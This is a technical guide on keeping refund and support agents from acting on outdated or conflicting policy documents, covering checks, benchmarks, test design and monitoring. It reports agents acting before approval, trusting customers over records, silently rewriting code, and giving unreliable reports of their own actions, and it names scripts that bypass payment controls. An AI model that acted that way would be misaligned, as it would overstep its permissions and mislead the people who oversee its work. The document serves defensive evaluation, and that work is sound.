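When the assistant finds a conflict, it can follow the authoritative source, show both rules, ask about the customer's circumstances, or decline to answer. The table shows the result of each option for a 45-day-old order. The correct result is to refuse a refund outside the contract region and give one inside it.

| Response | Outside the contract region | Inside the contract region |
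|---|---|---|
| Prefer the 2026 policy | Correctly refuses | Wrongly refuses unless the policy's record includes the exception |
| Show both rules | Leaves the customer to choose | Leaves the customer to choose |
| Ask about the region | Correctly refuses if the software has excluded the 2023 copies | Correctly allows the refund |
| Decline and pass the case on | Correct after a delay, if staff know the rule | Correct after a delay, if staff know the rule |

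When two documents give different rules, the assistant should usually work out the customer's circumstances before checking which document is more authoritative, because that check can't resolve the conflict if both rules are right. The assistant should ask only about details that determine which rule applies, such as the region. If the order record already contains the region, the assistant should look it up, since a customer may not know which region counts or may give the answer that suits them.

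If both rules still appear to cover the customer, the assistant should follow the one recorded as replacing the other, or the copy that the owner has marked as authoritative. It shouldn't choose a rule because it is longer, newer or appears more often in the search results.

Showing both conflicting rules suits an employee who can check which one applies, but it is a poor response to a customer asking about a refund, because the company should know its own rule. Air Canada could not avoid liability by pointing to a correct page elsewhere on its site, and a reply with two conflicting rules gives the customer even less guidance.

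The assistant should decline to answer when the rules cover the same person and nothing shows which one applies, as with the police department's two-hour and four-hour refresher courses. It can still answer any part of the question on which the documents agree. If the retailer's refund window were in doubt, it could confirm that a 20-day-old purchase qualifies and refer only orders between 31 and 60 days old to the returns department.

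The software should send every unresolved conflict to the subject's owner, with the question that exposed it. The owner should handle these alerts before those from the search of the whole store, because someone has already needed the answer. If the returns department answers that customer but doesn't correct the documents, the next customer who asks will run into the same conflict.

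## Checking before an agent acts on a document

When an assistant only answers questions, the person reading the reply may notice a mistake. A refund agent, however, applies the rule it finds in a document and pays before a person has seen the text. Customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed, so the error can continue for months.

The same error can also recur, because refund requests are worded similarly and the search tends to return the same passages in the same order. One badly ranked policy can therefore affect hundreds of payments.

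When an agent's action breaks a rule, reversing the action doesn't always undo the breach. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 bill from it has broken the rule, even if a later refund restores the balance.

### What the retailer's fault costs

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month from customers outside the contract region, and 800 of them concern orders 31 to 60 days old. Only those 800 can go wrong, because the old and new policies agree on the rest. If the old rule decides 10% of them and the average refund is £60, the monthly cost is:

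800 × 10% × £60 = 80 × £60 = £4,800

That comes to £57,600 a year. The 10% is the least certain figure here. In the kettle case, three passages with a 60-day window ranked above the 2026 policy, and the same ranking would probably recur for most requests. If the assistant applied the old rule to all 800 requests, the cost would be £48,000 a month. But the shop gets the goods back. If it can resell a £60 kettle for £40, it loses £20 per refund, and the 80 wrong refunds cost £1,600 a month.

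Routine spot checks can miss a fault of this size. The 80 wrong refunds are 0.8% of all requests, so a manager who checks 100 requests at random has a 45% chance of finding none of them. If the manager instead checked a random 100 of the 800 orders in the disputed range, the sample would contain about ten wrong refunds.

### Checks that could have stopped the payment

The table lists four checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. Approval by a person is the strongest check only if that person has better information than the agent.

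| Check | Would it have stopped the kettle refund? | Main cost | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite the rule and its status | Yes, if the software rejects ended and undated documents | Keeping every record up to date | The record may be wrong |
| Confirm the window in the system of record | Yes, if the agent uses the answer | Building and maintaining a table of rules | The agent may ignore the answer |
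| Enforce the window in the refund software | Yes | Changing and retesting the software | The coded rule can go out of date |
| Ask a person | Only if the person checks the current rule | Staff time and delay | The person may read the same old page |

### Citing the rule and its status

Agents seldom cite the source of a rule unprompted. In the coding tests by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents used an outdated path from an instruction file in 133 runs but cited the file first in only 2 of them. The software therefore has to require a citation and check it.

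*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* sets out such a check for the financial firm whose agent kept applying an old identity-check rule:

1. Find the policies for this task and jurisdiction.
2. Keep the approved ones.
3. Keep those whose effective date has passed and whose expiry date has not.
4. Take the highest version and confirm that nobody has altered its text.
5. If no policy is left, send the case to a person.

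The software attaches the chosen version of the document to the case, and no tool runs until a version is attached. For refunds, the third step would have to use the purchase date instead of today's date.

These steps would not have caught the firm's own error, because the old rule stayed approved until someone approved its replacement. The paper suggests treating an unapproved replacement as a warning and sending the affected cases to staff. That would catch such errors, but a slow approver could then leave staff with a large queue.

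AWS recommends a simpler version, which flags text that has been in the index for too long. This check measures how long ago the company last copied a document into the index, but not whether the document's rule is in force.

### Confirming the deciding value

A refund decision depends on the purchase date, the region and the length of the refund window. The agent can look these up instead of taking them from a passage. IBM advises companies to extract rules, exceptions and thresholds from their documents and offer them through structured interfaces, which take requests and return answers in a fixed format. The retailer could keep a small table of refund windows by region and purchase date. The agent would send "outside the contract region, 26 April" and get back "30 days".

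The table needs an owner, like any document, and it suits rules that can be stated as a number or a yes-or-no answer. Its main weakness is that the model can receive the right value and not use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 test episodes in which the text retrieved from an agent's memory included the latest value, and the agents acted on that value in only 30 of them.

Agents may also believe a customer over the company's records. In one test in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a bank's system shows the agent that a dispute is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credit the account without checking.

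### Enforcing the rule in the refund software

The refund tool can calculate the order's age, look up the refund window and reject the payment if the order is too old, even if the agent has relied on an outdated help article or been persuaded by the customer. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends putting hard controls like this outside the model because a policy in the prompt loses influence over a long task.

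The control protects only the payments that pass through it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* identifies bypasses, such as a script that calls the payment system directly, as the main way this kind of control fails in practice. Adding controls to existing tools also takes work. The firm had to change and retest every tool just to attach a case number to each call.

Checking some rules takes judgement, such as deciding whether the customer asked for the cancellation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which combines code with a decision model. A language model first turns the policy into checks. Whenever the agent proposes an action that would change a record, code tests facts in the company's data, such as dates and amounts. The decision model then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can revise its proposal.

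JevAct helped all eight agents on a telecom support benchmark. It raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in all three attempts from 74.6% to 82.5%. The airline tasks are closer to refunds because they depend on whether the agent is allowed to book, cancel or change a flight. On these tasks, four of the six agents became more reliable with JevAct and two became less reliable.

Two of JevAct's design choices would worry a company that pays out money. After two rejections, JevAct lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked. It also discards questions that flag more than 10% of a tool's calls during development, which removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. Discarding them reduces false alarms but could also remove a check on a rule the agent often breaks.

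Coded rules also become outdated. If nobody changed the refund software on 1 March, it would still allow 60 days and approve the kettle refund. If someone entered 30 days for everyone, the software would refuse customers in the contract region. The formal checks described earlier can show that two coded rules conflict, but not that a rule is out of date.

The retailer can reduce this risk by having the software read the refund window from the same table that the agent queries, and by updating that table whenever it publishes a new policy. It should also log every disagreement between the agent and the software. When the software rejects a refund that the agent approved, either the agent has misapplied the policy or one of them has the wrong rule. If both still use the old 60-day window, they won't disagree and the log won't show the error.

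### Asking a person

Human approval is worth its cost when:

p × r × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *r* is the share of errors the approver catches, *L* is the loss from a wrong action and *c* is the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs £2 and the approver catches 80% of errors. For orders 31 to 60 days old, a review saves an average of 10% × 80% × £60 = £4.80, which is more than it costs. Across all 10,000 requests, it saves an average of only 38p per request. For a £5,000 payment, a review is worthwhile if more than 1 payment in 2,000 is wrong.

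Software that can pick out the 800 orders can also reject the invalid ones, so staff should review only the cases that code can't settle, such as a customer whose region is unclear. Staff approval also takes time. In the identity-check deployment, the agent completed about four in five cases the same day, and the rest spent up to a week in a queue for human review.

If the approver relies on the same old page as the agent, *r* is close to zero and the review is wasted. Someone in the retailer's call centre who still has the 60-day script would approve the kettle refund in good faith. At Amazon, too, information from the outdated wiki passed through a person before it led to action. The approval screen should therefore show the order's age and the current refund window from the rules table alongside the agent's explanation. *HANDBOOK.md* found that an agent's report was the least reliable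 record of what it had done.

The payment software should also refuse to act until it has a valid approval. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to act before approval 88 times over 150 runs. Their rules also require fresh approval if the terms change, so that approval for a £60 refund can't be used for a £600 one.

### How well agents follow company policy

Agents often take the wrong action even when the documents are consistent. The benchmark from Shi and colleagues has 97 customer requests at a simulated bank. On average, a request depends on 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent passes if the bank's database ends up in the right state. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to request the increase first.

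The best score in March 2026 was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. Scores have risen quickly since. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, lists GPT-5.5 at 37.4%, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. These scores aren't strictly comparable because the test conditions differ. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent, completing only 20.6% of tasks on all four of four attempts.

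Finding the right documents was the smaller part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% when it had to search and 39.7% when the researchers gave it every document it needed. Removing the search therefore eliminated only about a fifth of its failures. The researchers also used language models to sort failures by cause:

- about 23% involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions
- about 14.5% involved products and rules that affect each other
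- about 5% involved doing things in the wrong order
- about 4% involved trusting the customer's word.

Outdated rules are missing from the list because the researchers built the documents to be consistent.

Zhao and colleagues did include outdated and conflicting rules. Their 50 tasks come from the procedures of a large payments company, with 789 documents and 601 business tools. To pass, an agent has to reach the customer's goal without breaking a rule. Claude Opus 5 passed 64.0% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol passed only 40.0% of the tasks on all three attempts.

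The researchers also gave one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the applicable documents at the start. Its score rose from 43.3% to 50.0%, but with so few tasks, part of that difference could be chance. When the model instead received everything the customer knew, it scored 70.0%. Many of its failures evidently came from not asking the customer the right questions or not keeping to the answers. This matters for rules with exceptions, because an agent that never finds out the customer's region can't choose between the 2026 policy and the regional clause.

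The study doesn't report how many failures came from following an outdated rule. The test documents state their scope and effective period, which real company documents often don't, so agents may do worse in a company with poor records.

No published experiment seems to isolate stale company policy as the cause of an agent's wrong actions. To test this, researchers could give an agent the same tasks with the old policy, the current policy, and both, then count the wrong payments in each case. Shen and colleagues came close by testing revoked transfer and release policies, but those policies were in the agent's stored memory rather than in a searched collection of company documents. *StaleBench* (2026) isolates stale retrieval, but again in agents' memories.

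Benchmark scores contain some errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a task that requires correct password records for five users, but the file check accepts five copies of one user's record. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits of τ-bench found expected answers that contradicted the written policy. Its researchers kept these mismatches, treating the written policy as flawed and the expected answer as what the company wanted. The mismatches therefore test whether an agent can learn that a document doesn't match the company's intention.

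### Outdated instruction files

The clearest evidence that an outdated document can cause harmful actions comes from the coding-agent experiment mentioned earlier. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used 40 small software projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17.

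Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. Because of this training, the retailer's agent may favour an old 60-day rule in its standing instructions over the current window it gets from a lookup.

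The added sentence told the agents to prioritise the existing code and report every inconsistency they found. With it, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the original tests passed in every run. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. A company could use a similar instruction to make its agents follow the rules table and report documents that contradict it, though nobody has shown that this works as well for policies.

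The conflicts were artificial, but outdated instruction files are common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey by Treude and Baltes that found outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 projects. For 24 days, even the Codex CLI project's file included an instruction for agents to update a deleted document.

Correcting an outdated instruction is better than deleting it. In the tests by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent used the old path once the file gave the new one. When the researchers instead deleted the outdated location from a procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. An agent that finds no refund window in a company's documents may likewise guess a common one.

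### Outdated memories

Agents with long-term memory can keep using an outdated rule after the company has corrected every document. *When Does Memory Help?* measured the harm from deliberately adding outdated records to several memory designs. At a 30% corruption level, the only statistically significant harm was 0.25 on the study's scale, in one hybrid design. In another design, a language model chose what to store and accepted corrupted records that a simpler program with fixed patterns had rejected.

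Customers can also reinforce an old rule by assuming it still applies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. The models had trouble recognising that one change can invalidate related memories, and they often accepted a question's outdated assumption. A refund agent could likewise accept an outdated 60-day return window when a customer writes, "I still have two weeks left of my 60 days, so how do I return this?"

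Procedures an agent has learned go out of date when the company's software changes. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 42 kinds of service over six versions, in which tools appeared, merged or disappeared. The best system completed 42.3% of the tasks. Methods that let agents save procedures helped at first, but the gains didn't reliably last as the tools changed. The customers' goals stayed the same throughout, so the benchmark covers outdated methods but not outdated rules.

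A refund agent can store the procedure for looking up the refund window, as long as the company updates that procedure when the software changes. The agent should look up the number of days for each request rather than store it, because a lookup takes little time and a stored figure, such as 60 days, can remain in use after the policy changes.

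## Testing the assistant with planted outdated and conflicting documents

After cleaning up its documents and adding checks, a company still has to test whether the assistant follows the current rule. A common test of RAG systems compares each answer with the retrieved text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this faithfulness and treats freshness, or whether the answer reflects the most recent valid sources, as a separate measure. The retailer's agent would score perfectly for faithfulness on the kettle refund, because every passage it received allowed 60 days.

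Another common test compares answers with a list of expected ones, but the list can also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular sets of factual questions. Among the questions whose answers change over time, 24% to 64% had an outdated expected answer. One set still listed China, not India, as the most populous country. On 17% to 24% of these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the up-to-date answer and was marked wrong. The percentages are approximate because the researchers looked up the current answers with software that was right about 90% of the time.

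If the retailer wrote its test in 2025, the test would mark the current answer, "30 days", as an error, and a team that adjusted the assistant to raise its score would push it back towards the old policy. Each expected answer should therefore list the dates for which it is valid, as should the rule it tests. The team should also remove some questions entirely. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists obsolete tasks and outdated assumptions among the reasons to retire a test.

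### Building the test from the retailer's documents

The tester asks the assistant the same question several times and changes only the documents. Every order in the table is 45 days old when the customer asks for a refund. The customer bought the kettle on 26 April and asks for the refund on 10 June, unless the table gives another date.

| Documents supplied | Customer | Correct answer | Correct action |
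|---|---|---|---|
| None | Outside the contract region | No rule found | Pass the case to staff |
| 2026 policy | Outside the region | 30 days | Refuse |
| 2023 policy | Outside the region | No current rule found | Pass the case to staff |
| Both policies | Outside the region | 30 days | Refuse |
| Four old copies and the 2026 policy | Outside the region | 30 days | Refuse |
| Both policies | Outside the region, bought 28 February, asks 14 April | 60 days | Pay |
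| 2026 policy and regional clause | Inside the region | 60 days | Pay |
| 2026 policy and regional clause | Outside the region | 30 days | Refuse |
| Two undated pages, one with 30 days and one with 60 | Outside the region | The pages disagree | Pass the case to staff |

If the system gives the model only the 2023 policy, with no end date, the model has no information showing that the policy has lapsed, so a payment made under it is a failure of the system rather than the model.

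The test should also ask the same questions about orders that are 20 and 70 days old. The two policies agree on those orders, so an assistant that has both policies and declines to answer is too cautious.

The old and current documents should look alike, or the model may choose between them by style. Ahmed and colleagues gave both the same format and changed only the recommendation. The retailer can use its real old policies where it has them and write the rest the way Li and colleagues did for their invented company facts. They wrote each outdated document in the present tense and surrounded the fact with plausible but irrelevant text. They also made the old value sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the new one, so that a model couldn't guess which was current from the direction of the change. The retailer should do the same, because an agent that always picks the stricter rule would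 pass any test in which every policy had become stricter.

Notices such as "replaced by the 2026 policy" need to be tested separately. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) asked a small model for the current value of 130 software facts that had changed. The model answered 95.4% correctly when given only the current value, and 84.6% when given a sentence with both the old and new values. A larger model may do better, but such notices can evidently distract some models even if they help others.

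As when tracing an error, each test is worth running both with the documents pasted into the prompt and with the assistant searching for them. When the assistant searches, it may retrieve only the old policy, even if the test was meant to supply both. The search must run on a copy of the index, because documents planted in the live index could reach customers.

### What to count

A single accuracy score would hide the difference between an assistant that pays too much and one that refuses too often. Five measures keep them apart:

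- *Harm from old documents*: of the questions the assistant answers correctly with the current document alone, the share it gets wrong once an old one is added.
- *Benefit from current documents*: of the questions it can't answer without a document, the share it gets right with the current one.
- *Conflicts noticed*: of the cases where nothing shows which rule applies, the share in which it reports the disagreement.
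- *Needless refusals*: of the cases the documents do settle, the share in which it declines to answer or passes the case on.
- *Valid old rules rejected*: of the cases an older rule still governs, the share in which it applies the newer one.

The harm measure, unlike the poisoning rate, can be used even when the model can't answer questions about the retailer's rules without documents. Ahmed and colleagues argue for measuring both benefit and harm, because a system that ignored every document would never be misled by an old one but would also gain nothing from accurate ones.

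Tests of an agent need separate counts for answers and actions, because the agent can explain the 30-day rule correctly and then make a payment that breaks it. Actions are easy to grade because the payment record shows what happened. Free-text answers are harder to grade. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends checking an automatic grader against human judgement on a representative sample.

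The automatic judge used by Ahmed and colleagues disagreed with the final human labels on 15 of 200 responses, and in 8 of those it accepted an unclear answer as the current one. A grader with that tendency would make a vague assistant look better than it is. The two human graders agreed on only 76% of the responses, so a third person settled the rest.

### A system that always prefers the newest file

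Suppose the assistant follows the most recently modified file. The regional clause has the latest date, 5 May 2026. Every order is again 45 days old.

| Test | Correct action | Newest-file system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies, bought 26 April | Refuse | Refuses | Pass |
| Four old copies and the 2026 policy | Refuse | Refuses | Pass |
| The same, after someone re-saves the help article | Refuse | Pays | Fail |
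| Both policies, bought 28 February | Pay | Refuses | Fail |
| 2026 policy and regional clause, inside the region | Pay | Pays | Pass |
| 2026 policy and regional clause, outside the region | Refuse | Pays | Fail |

A company that ran only the first two tests would give this system a perfect score, but the last test shows that its correct payment inside the region was luck.

Yadav measured a similar method, which put the most recently stored statements first. It gave the old value for only about 1 of the 130 questions, but it attempted only 72, probably because recent statements on other subjects had pushed out the relevant ones. Yadav then stored all the old statements a second time, as if the software had re-read an old file, and the method's accuracy fell from 51% to 7%.

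A proprietary memory system that retires a value when a new one arrives scored far better at first, at 98.5%, but fell to 10.8% after the old statements returned. Forbidding retired values to come back raised its score to 97.7%. That fix would fail if the retailer really went back to 60 days, for instance over Christmas. Whether the old rule returns by mistake or by decision, the software receives 60, then 30, then 60, so no method that uses only the values and their order can always be right. The test should therefore include both an old file that someone uploads again by mistake and a signed decision to restore the old rule.

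### How many questions

Suppose the agent makes no wrong payments in *n* independent trials. The highest true failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

| Independent trials without a failure | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 1%, the retailer would still make about 8 wrong refunds a month on its 800 orders between 31 and 60 days old. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. These numbers apply to each measure separately, because 300 tests of the ordinary 30-day rule don't measure how often the agent rejects an old rule that is still valid.

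Comparing two versions of the assistant takes more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 5%, the retailer would need about 430 independent questions for each version. It would usually need fewer if both versions answered the same questions. NAAIMES recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, along with varied questions and test conditions close to real use. For the retailer, that means using customers' own wording in the questions and running the test with the live system's prompt and number of passages.

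Rewordings of one question are not independent trials. "Can I return this kettle?" and "Is it too late to send my kettle back?" depend on the same rule and will often retrieve the same passages. If the agent handles one correctly, it will probably handle the other correctly too. With *m* rewordings of each question, the number of independent trials that *n* results are worth is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

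Here ρ measures how alike the results for one question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the retailer writes 10 questions and words each one 30 ways, giving 300 results. If ρ is 0.5, those results are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% even if the assistant passes every one. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 10 trials, and the upper limit rises to 26%. A test with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to assume it is 1 and count only the 10 questions.

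Ahmed and colleagues allowed for this when they checked their judge. The 200 responses came from 152 questions, so they calculated the margin of error by resampling questions instead of single responses. NIST, the US government's standards agency, goes further in a 2026 report. It separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent, and uses a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation comes from the questions.

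Rewording the test questions and repeating runs still help show whether the agent is consistent, but testing more rules, such as those on delivery, warranties and loyalty points, gives better coverage. If only 40 of a company's rules have ever changed, it can test all 40. The results will be a good measure of how the agent handles those rules, but weak evidence of how it will handle the next rule to change.

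General guidance on the rest of the process is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on testing language models, open for comment until March 2026. NAAIMES leaves tests of agents largely to other documents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers agents and sets out four stages for designing a test around an organisation's own goals. It was also a draft, open for comment until October.

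### After launch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Two of the problems it describes are a lack of reliable correct answers to compare live output with, and disagreement over whether events or the calendar should trigger a new evaluation. Both are easier to solve for company policies, because the person who approves a change knows the new answer and the day it takes effect.

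That person can write a few test questions before the policy is published, with the old answer, the new one and the dates for each. The old answer should stay in the test. Ouyang and colleagues update their Wikipedia questions every month and keep each superseded answer, marked as outdated. At the retailer, "60 days" becomes wrong for a kettle bought in March but remains right for one bought in February.

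The retailer should rerun the whole test whenever it changes a policy, the model, the prompt or the search settings. A weekly run would also catch unannounced changes, such as a re-saved file.

Watching real refunds would reveal a missed policy change too late. Purchases made before 1 March keep the old terms, so an agent that missed the change would make no wrong payment until 1 April, when purchases from 1 March become 31 days old. But it would fail a test question asked on 1 March about a kettle bought that day. To check the agent's actions as well as its answers, testers can set the practice system's clock forward to April.

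The retailer should also measure how long the assistant takes to switch to the new policy. It can ask the new question every hour and stop timing when, say, 20 answers in a row are correct. If the policy takes effect after its approval, as this one did, the retailer should measure the delay from the effective date, because 60 days was the right answer until then. Recording when staff approved the policy, when they published it, and when the index received it shows which step was slow.

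Participants in the workshops also wanted a baseline error rate and a threshold for action. If the assistant normally gets 1% of questions wrong, a run of 300 independent questions will produce about 3 errors on average, and chance alone will produce 8 or more in only about 1% of runs. Eight errors would therefore be a reasonable threshold for investigating. A wrong payment in the test is worth tracing to its cause even if it is the only error.

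The software should log which document governed each action, with its version, the purchase date, the customer's region and the model. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across systems and that monitoring can intrude on privacy. Storing the order number with each entry links the records without copying the customer's conversation.

The retailer can search this log daily for payments made under a document that didn't cover the purchase. When someone discovers a wrong rule, the retailer can also use the log to list the customers it affected. The search can't detect a wrong date in a document's record, or cases where the model received one document and followed another, so the returns department should still check a random sample of payments against the signed policy.
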